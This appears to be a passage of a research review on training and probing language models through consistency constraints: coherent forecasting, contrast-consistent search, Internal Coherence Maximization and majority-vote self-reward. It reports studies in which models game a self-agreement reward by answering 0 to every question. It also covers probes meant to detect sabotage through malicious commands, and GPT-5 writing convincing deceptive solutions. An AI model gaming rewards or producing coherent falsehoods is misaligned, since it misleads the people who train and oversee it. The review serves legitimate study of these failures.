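The forecasters in that study date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, from betting against the 14 answers. This measure detects any violation of the laws of probability among those answers, whereas a list of checks can miss some.

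The ranking of the models by coherence almost matched their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small. Every Brier score lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the models differed widely in coherence, with a guaranteed profit ranging from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so a good forecaster has little room to stand out. The correlation may also be too high, because some of the models could have seen the actual returns in their training data, and a model that had memorized them would be both accurate and coherent.

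Coherence was also easy to change without giving the model any knowledge. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the model's answers much less coherent. Adding a real news headline about the company did too, even though a headline should help a forecaster if it has any effect.

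*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains why consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy when a model rates all the options in one query. A model that sees the options together can use simple arithmetic to make its probabilities add up. When the model judged each option separately, the coherence of its confidence correlated with whether its answer was correct.

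A model's calibration can also improve without its consistency improving. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of improving calibration left violations of coherence unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even when they appeared well calibrated.

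Yuan and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiment. They used GPT-5.1 with a news search to forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data. For each question, they generated several related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version of the same event, and then tried different ways of reconciling the forecasts. The simplest was to move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, as in de Finetti's theorem. They also asked GPT-5.1 to revise its own forecasts to satisfy every constraint.

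Their main method used a smaller language model that read all the related forecasts along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. They trained it to reduce the violations, the distance from the original forecasts, and the Brier score on past questions with known outcomes. The next table shows how each method changed the results on new questions, where negative numbers are improvements. The first violations column covers sets of probabilities that should add up to one, and the second covers events that should be no more probable than their consequences.

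| Method | Brier score | Violations of totals | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 revises its own forecasts | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the penalty for violations | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
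| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |

The two methods that produced perfect consistency were among the least helpful for accuracy, and one of them reduced it. Removing the consistency penalty from training left accuracy about the same (the difference between 9.32% and 9.69% is well within chance), while removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues' method does achieve its stated aim of consistency without a loss of accuracy. But the extra accuracy came from the evidence in the reasoning and from training on known outcomes, with no measurable contribution from the penalty.

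They give a simple example of why consistency alone helps so little. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, and the nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. Deciding which forecast to trust requires looking at the reasons behind each one.

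Making a forecaster more accurate seems to improve its consistency more dependably than making it more consistent improves its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of real events, and its forecasts became both more accurate and more consistent.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training models to be consistent by using the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty, since it is quick to compute and requires no labels. Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. But he notes that a fully coherent model could still have "terrible" beliefs, and he recommends the penalty only alongside other training signals. None of the experiments on newer models described here trained a forecaster on consistency alone and then compared its forecasts with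 outcomes. The closest are the two methods Yuan and colleagues used to impose perfect consistency after the forecasts were made, which changed the Brier score by only a few percent, one for the better and one for the worse.

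## When many answers pass, which one does a model give?

The constraints cannot determine which answer the model gives, because every answer in the feasible set satisfies them equally well. The choice depends on what the model has already learned, how people word the questions, and how the training method searches for a solution. In the experiments below, training usually finds a salient feature, which is a property of the inputs that the model represents strongly. When that feature is truth, constraints can work almost as well as correct labels.

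### Contrast-consistent search

A language model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception even if something inside it represents the correct answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that inner answer without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, ignores what the model writes and reads its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. It has four steps:

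1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Its outputs, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, are meant to be the probabilities that each text is true.

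For each question, the training loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe can satisfy this rule by answering 0.5 to everything. The second part rewards confidence, since it is small only if one of the two outputs is close to 0, but answering 0 to everything would be enough to minimize it. Combining the two parts rules out both degenerate solutions, because a probe that always outputs the same number k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is never below 0.2, while confident and opposite answers bring the loss to zero.

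Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth satisfies this rule and that few other features in a language model probably do. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, their probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias towards one of the two options. A probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions paired with wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe that read its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for finding hidden knowledge should stay accurate when the model's answers get worse, as the probe did here. However, this evidence comes from a single model, because the misleading examples had little effect on most of the others.

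Even a probe that separates true statements from false ones perfectly does not show which group is true, because reversing every answer leaves the outputs just as confident and consistent. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the more accurate of the two versions. They point out that conjunctions could in principle identify the right one. If A is true and B is false, a reversed probe would call A false but "A and B" true, which breaks the rule that a conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts.

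### Why any labelling passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss leaves far more undetermined than the direction. The proof takes any yes-or-no labelling of the questions, however arbitrary, and a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 for a question labelled yes and 0 for one labelled no.

- The first part of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
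- The second part is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is a sum of squares, so it can't be lower than zero, and this probe is optimal because its loss is zero. It answers each question according to the labelling h, which could be the truth, its reverse, or the result of a coin toss for each question. With 40 questions, more than a trillion labellings achieve the same minimum loss.

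A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", which add up to 1.1. Replacing each output by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9, so the total still misses 1 by 0.1. By doing this for selected questions, we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like at the same loss. (The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.) The mirror-image forecaster passes because of the same kind of symmetry.

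The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A weighted sum of activations can reproduce any labelling of a small enough set of questions, but not every labelling of a large one. Even with a small set, a probe that had merely memorized random labels would do no better than chance on new questions. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained did much better than chance on new questions, so they must have found something that the model represents. Neither the theorems nor the loss can establish whether it is truth.

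### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, which gave the probes a second feature to find. The probes had classified the reviews well without these words. Their accuracy then fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, which determined the feature each one found.

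Such words are unlikely in real data, so the next test used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict on the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The constraint does not prevent this because exactly one text in each contrast pair agrees with Alice, so "agrees with Alice" satisfies the negation rule as perfectly as "is true" does.

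In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It never gave her answer to the current question. Almost half of the probes still gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, while doing well on other topics.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, but the unsupervised probes found something more prominent. The effect varied between models. The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions. The probes picked up Alice's opinion in that model only when the prompt repeated it several times, and the test with companies showed no effect.

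Another comparison suggests that the consistency constraint contributed little even when contrast-consistent search worked. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, has no such constraint. Applied to the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair, it gave similar answers to contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it is 97% to 98% as effective on the original experiments. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, which make truth one of the largest remaining differences between the texts.

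### Labels that predict one another

If prior knowledge makes the choice, a method might do better by using it deliberately. Internal Coherence Maximization, the algorithm that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced in 2025, does this. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm takes each example in turn, shows the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that example's label. It then adds up these logarithms. α sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers started with α = 50.

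Their example has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possibilities tied. One labels honesty and cheating as more harmless, and another labels lying and writing correct code as more harmless. In both, the labels don't predict each other well because no familiar concept fits the combination. A third possibility labels lying and cheating as more harmless. It follows a clear pattern, but the model has learned from text to associate "harmless" with honesty, so the correct possibility, honesty and writing correct code, scores higher.

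The score includes a logical term because mutual predictability alone can favor a degenerate solution. If every example is labeled "true", the next label is very easy to predict. Suppose there are 100 statements in 50 opposed pairs, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each label in the all-true set a probability of 0.99. With natural logarithms, the correct labels score about −10.5 and the all-true labels about −1. α multiplies this difference of 9.5 to about 475, while the all-true set has only 50 contradictory pairs, or 100 if each is counted in both directions. With these invented numbers, the penalty for contradictions would therefore be too small to rule out the all-true labels. In practice, the researchers similarly found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly whenever it adds a label.

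How much the logical part matters depends on the task. When the researchers removed it, the algorithm almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers regard mutual predictability as the main source of the method's success.

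The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on different labels, and the best result from contrast-consistent search. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. In the last task, it had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
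|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The gender task is the most interesting for questions that people can't answer well, because five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. Their labels would have made poor training data, and the model did far better without them. On TruthfulQA, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and the final accuracy dropped only moderately because the algorithm gradually corrected them.

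They then used the method at a commercial scale, training a reward model, which scores responses, on 5,000 comparisons that a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled for itself. They used this reward model to train an assistant, which scored about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored the responses, so the result measures agreement with Anthropic's own standards, though the human labels were supposed to teach those same standards.

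The method fails when nothing leads the model to the desired concept. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The algorithm did no better than chance, because poems can be ranked coherently in many ways and neither the poems nor the question pointed to this one. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that people still have to describe the task.

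### How much did the search for coherence add?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the algorithm mattered. For each part, they measured how far it closed the gap between a model with no examples and one that had seen many correctly labeled examples.

Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. A slightly better method used the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, after making them logically consistent. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of giving it examples. The method never calculated mutual predictability, although answering new questions based on earlier answers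 probably increases it.

These findings make the original results less surprising, but not wrong. The models could already do most of these tasks, and almost any reasonable prompt was enough to get them to do so. Teaching a model something new is different. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points. Models trained on their own labels mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50% to 55% accuracy.

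The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if both were actually true or both actually false, and opposite labels otherwise. Writing that rule requires knowing which answers match in truth. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the dataset counts London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as false answers. The rule gives all four the same label, so a model that correctly labels London false automatically labels the other three correctly. Some of the 90.9% therefore comes from the correct labels used to write the rule.

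Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full algorithm. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the algorithm's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A researcher would have needed correct labels to notice the peak and stop there.

Qiu and colleagues saw the same danger in a related method. They had a small Llama model repeatedly answer 100 maths problems, each time with some of its other answers in view. When it relied only on its latest answers, it sometimes collapsed to a narrow set of coherent but poor ones. They reduced this danger by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state. Accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%, so on average some of the gains were lost in later rounds.

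### When truth is not the most salient feature

The standard tests are convenient because truth is usually the most prominent thing to find in them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests without this and other conveniences. They used Llama 3.1 models and a range of methods, including contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and repeatedly using a model's own answers as examples. They did not run Internal Coherence Maximization, which takes much more compute, or any method that fine-tunes the model.

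The model first had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a distraction to one solution at random:

- If the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- If one solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- If one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

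Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their only evidence that the opinion is the most salient is that it did the most damage.

Features that occur naturally caused larger problems. One dataset contains statements by politicians and others, each labeled as accurate or inaccurate and as left- or right-leaning. Every method succeeded when the prompt was to identify left-wing statements. When the prompt was to identify factually correct statements, all but one type of method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt was to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A clear task description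 is therefore not always enough to direct the search to the right feature.

The second set of tests concerned unbalanced data. Someone who wants to detect sabotage will have many examples of harmless behaviour and few or none of sabotage. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75.

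On maths problems, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did as well as with balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. A simple argument would explain the first result. If every training claim is correct, then every "Yes" text in the contrast pairs is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the average of each group removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. But by the same argument, the methods should also fail when all the solutions are incorrect, so the argument must be missing something.

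In the last set of tests, some questions had no correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. Their measure of confidence is 50% if a method's scores are spread the same way on both kinds of question, and close to 100% if nearly all the variation is within the maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the methods under test reached 60% on this measure.

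A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), describes what went wrong. Some methods had learned to separate maths from politics instead of true from false. The method that reuses the model's own answers marked every politically liberal answer as correct. That is a consistent way to answer political questions, and a model trained on it would sound as confident as one reporting facts.

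### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tried to improve the methods, for example by combining up to 256 probes, hoping that some would have found truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They let the probes vote and reversed any that disagreed with the majority. On the political statements, only a combination built from principal components followed accuracy better than political leaning, and it did not repeat this success with the online comments. Combining probes helps if their errors differ, but if most of them have found the same wrong feature, the vote follows that feature. A majority-vote reward, which trains a model towards its own most common answer, has the same weakness.

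The other idea was to train a probe on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and apply it to the hard ones. On the computer commands, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama model, well above every method trained on the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller model. It also failed some of the other tests, including the one with political statements, and adding the constraint loss to the easy labels did not make it reliable.

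The best result on the commands did not come from constraints alone, because it also used labels on easy questions as an anchor. Strikingly, labels about the size of numbers could help identify malicious software. The larger model presumably represents the truth of both kinds of statement in a similar way, and the easy labels indicated which feature to read.

### What prior knowledge supplies

A pretrained model has learned a lot about which answers go together, and Qiu and colleagues found that this can expose deliberate falsehoods. They asked GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones for sets of about five related maths problems. A very small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each one separately. But the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more, so they scored higher on a measure of coherence across the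 set. GPT-5 had not been trained to do well on that measure, and such training might have taught it to write falsehoods that fit together better.

The most coherent set of answers is not always the most accurate, even if the prior knowledge is perfect. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with each of the four combinations equally common at 17.5%. If we guess both of a stranger's choices, mayonnaise twice is the most probable combination and therefore the most coherent. It is more likely than mustard and ketchup to be entirely right, but also more likely to be entirely wrong, and it gets an average of 0.6 answers right, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup.

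Prior knowledge can also make errors harder to notice. The Internal Coherence Maximization paper compared the method's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. Models learned much better from the method's labels, probably because those labels matched a concept the model already had. This helps if the concept is close to the truth, but if it is a popular misconception, the errors will follow it and the model will learn them just as easily.

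Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist however many consistency rules people add. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet. A coherent person's beliefs obey the laws of logic and probability, so a method that looks for a consistent set of beliefs may find someone else's instead of the model's own. An earlier reply was that a model contains only a few such sets, so people could examine each one to find the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many. Nobody has counted them, but even a short list would not identify the true set without further evidence.

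The difficulty is greatest when two features agree on every question that people can check. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that correct labels do not help in that case. In the experiment, a language model played a game in which it should tell a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite number to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are the same. A probe trained on correctly labelled conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from including rivals. In another test, however, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

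People who evaluate a model trained on constraints are in a similar position. On the questions they can grade, the truth usually matches what well-informed people believe, so a high score could come from a model that gives the truth or from one that gives the accepted opinion. The two models' answers differ where the accepted opinion is wrong, and there the graders would mark the true answer as a mistake.

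## What happens when a language model is rewarded only for agreeing with itself?

Accuracy usually rises at first, because the answer a model gives most often is more likely to be right than any single response. If training continues on a large set of questions, many models end up giving the same answer to every question, which earns full reward but is almost always wrong.

### How the majority-vote reward works

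Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a majority-vote reward, which repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and have the model answer each one many times. They used 16 questions and 32 responses to each.
2. Find the most common final answer to each question.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that ends in that answer and 0 to every other response.
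4. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely. The adjusted model then casts the next round of votes.

Suppose a model answers a maths question 20 times. Eight responses give the wrong answer 12, seven give the right answer 15, and five give other wrong answers. If the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.4. Each response of 12 is then 0.6 above average and each response of 15 is 0.4 below it, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

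If each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, the probabilities change like this:

| Rounds of training | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.85% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The table assumes that the more probable answer wins every vote. With 32 responses, the right answer would win the first vote about a third of the time by luck, and a few early wins could put it ahead permanently.

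Rewarding a model only for agreeing with itself imposes a very weak constraint. The model must give the same final answer each time it sees the same question, but its answers to different questions need not be consistent with each other. Any fixed list of answers, one per question, earns full reward. Experiments with this reward therefore show what an optimizer does when the constraint rules out almost nothing, and they are much weaker evidence about training on a rich set of constraints.

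### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three other competition sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it had trained on. On two of the sets, training with majority voting worked as well as training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did for a model trained on correct answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell. The model trained on correct answers kept improving, and the peak was about 75% of that model's final accuracy. When accuracy collapsed, the agreement reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with 1 and a few unrelated words. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

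*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for settings that would keep training from collapsing. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, rewarding it either for matching the majority vote among its own answers or for confidence, measured in four ways, and tuned each method separately. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 updates. In one of the majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates while the model's agreement with itself kept rising, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies.

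One confidence reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a response, which favours short responses, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model filled its responses with repetition.

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is stronger than their results support. Their model remained stable for 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. On the full set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on written reasoning received correct rewards more than 80% of the time throughout the run. For a related model without that earlier training, the share fell to nearly zero by update 200. Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse for three full passes by training on only the easiest third of DAPO.

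Small sets probably help because the model soon agrees with itself on every question. All the responses to a question then get the same reward, so none is above average and the updates barely change the model. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model disagrees with itself.

The early gains may also be due more to the model than to the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model had probably seen many of these problems before. In another study they cite, it reconstructed 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

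Other models gain less. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting produced lasting improvement only in a model with extra maths training. Llama 3.2 3B improved substantially only after they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. This fits the earlier finding that coherence methods mostly bring out what a model has already learned.

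### The right calculation, then zero

Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. They give two of its responses from update 846.

One question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that 0.2 moles of sucrose, at 342 grams per mole, is 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other question was how to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque, τ₀, against friction that grows with speed at a rate k. The model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other responses to those questions also gave 0 as the final answer.

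In these two examples, the model could still solve the problem. But the vote counts only final answers, and responses can agree more easily on 0 than on 68.4 because any response can end in 0, while a calculation can go wrong in many places.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model rewarded for matching its own majority answer could earn that reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. Their alternative also takes the reasoning into account. After each step of a response, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer found among its responses. A response scores well if its own answer is the most probable one after most of its steps. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on a maths test when trained with this reward, compared with 51.8% when trained with a standard method that uses correct answers.

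This would penalize the sugar response as long as some other response still ended in 68.4, because the reasoning favours that answer. If every response ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, and each response is perfectly consistent by the paper's formula. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, partly to keep the answers from becoming identical.

### Why the first majority tends to win

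He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a single question. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable, its probability converges to 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

The proof uses a standard training objective, which combines the reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible update raises it to

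p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the table above, the odds double each round, which corresponds to a β of about 1.44. Real updates produce only part of this increase, so the increases could in principle shrink fast enough for the probability to level off below 100%.

They saw much the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with one of the confidence rewards. In 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

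The theorem explains the early gains well, but it does not explain the collapse. Suppose single responses are right 45% of the time and the majority answer is right on 60% of the questions. If the model comes to always give its initial majority answer to each question, accuracy rises from 45% to 60% and stays there. Accuracy can fall below 45% only if the majority answers change, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

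They can change because the model uses the same weights for every question. The theorem treats questions separately, so it cannot represent a habit that earns reward on all of them at once, such as ending every response in 0. A model that followed the theorem exactly would be wrong in a different way on each question.

### Can exploration rescue the right answer?

One possible remedy is exploration, which here means any addition to the reward or training loss that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much exploration is needed for a single question. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another response agrees with it, and exploration pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability with strength c.

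- If c is below 1/n, one answer takes over, and it is almost always the one that was most probable at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers become equally probable.
- In between, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. At a strength of 0.05, the leading answer ends up with a probability of about 95% and each of the others with about 0.5%. Above 0.28, each answer has a probability of 10%, so the model's answer is random.

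Neither result puts the right answer first if it started out less probable than a wrong one. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order of probability. If two answers ever became equally probable, they would receive identical updates and stay equal, so neither can overtake the other. In the example with 12 and 15, exploration can keep 15 among the responses but cannot move it ahead of 12.

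The proof covers the average update on one question. In practice, a lucky vote or something the model learns from another question can still change the order.

They also tested exploration on MATH-500 with a smaller Qwen maths model. A bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was right, but a single response was less likely to be right than with ordinary majority voting. The extra variety therefore helps only if something other than the vote can pick out the right answer.

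### Why wrong votes can still help

Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), which applied this kind of training to test questions. At the start of training, 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

A reward is correct if a right response gets 1 or a wrong response gets 0. Suppose that, of 20 responses to a question, two share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 17 each give a different wrong answer. The vote chooses the shared wrong answer, so three rewards are incorrect, because the two responses that share it get 1 and the right response gets 0. The other 17 responses correctly get 0, so 85% of the rewards are correct.

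This advantage depends on the mistakes being scattered. In the example with 12 and 15, only the five responses with other answers, 25% of the total, get the correct reward. If every response gives the same wrong answer, none of the rewards is correct. So the advantage shrinks as training makes the model agree with itself.

Even at 85%, the update still favours the wrong answer on that question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) look at the whole batch to explain why the model can improve anyway. Each update adds up the adjustments from many questions. They calculated the adjustment each response would cause, then compared the total when rewards are based on majority votes with the total when they are based on correct answers.

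Wilson and colleagues measured how similar the totals were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 256 maths questions 16 times each. The two totals had a similarity of 0.61 when both halves of the questions used correct answers, and 0.60 when one half used majority votes instead. The votes therefore moved the update in almost exactly the direction that correct answers would have. The results for four other models were similar.

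The update from a question accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues calculated that the total update would still make a correct response more likely on 82% of them, because the updates from other questions outweighed the one from the wrong answer.

The mistakes cancel because they point in unrelated directions, while the adjustments from correct answers partly share a direction. Making the batch four times as large quadruples the shared part but only doubles the sum of the unrelated mistakes. On questions where the majority was right, the adjustments from correct answers had an average similarity of 0.022 across questions. The average for the errors that voting introduced was 0.0004.

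The kind of mistake can matter more than the number of mistakes. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same, but it changed completely when they reversed the same share according to response length. They expect majority voting to fail where mistakes are shared, as with a common misconception. The habit of answering 0 is also a shared mistake, since it pushes the model the same way on every question, which would explain how training can start well and still collapse.

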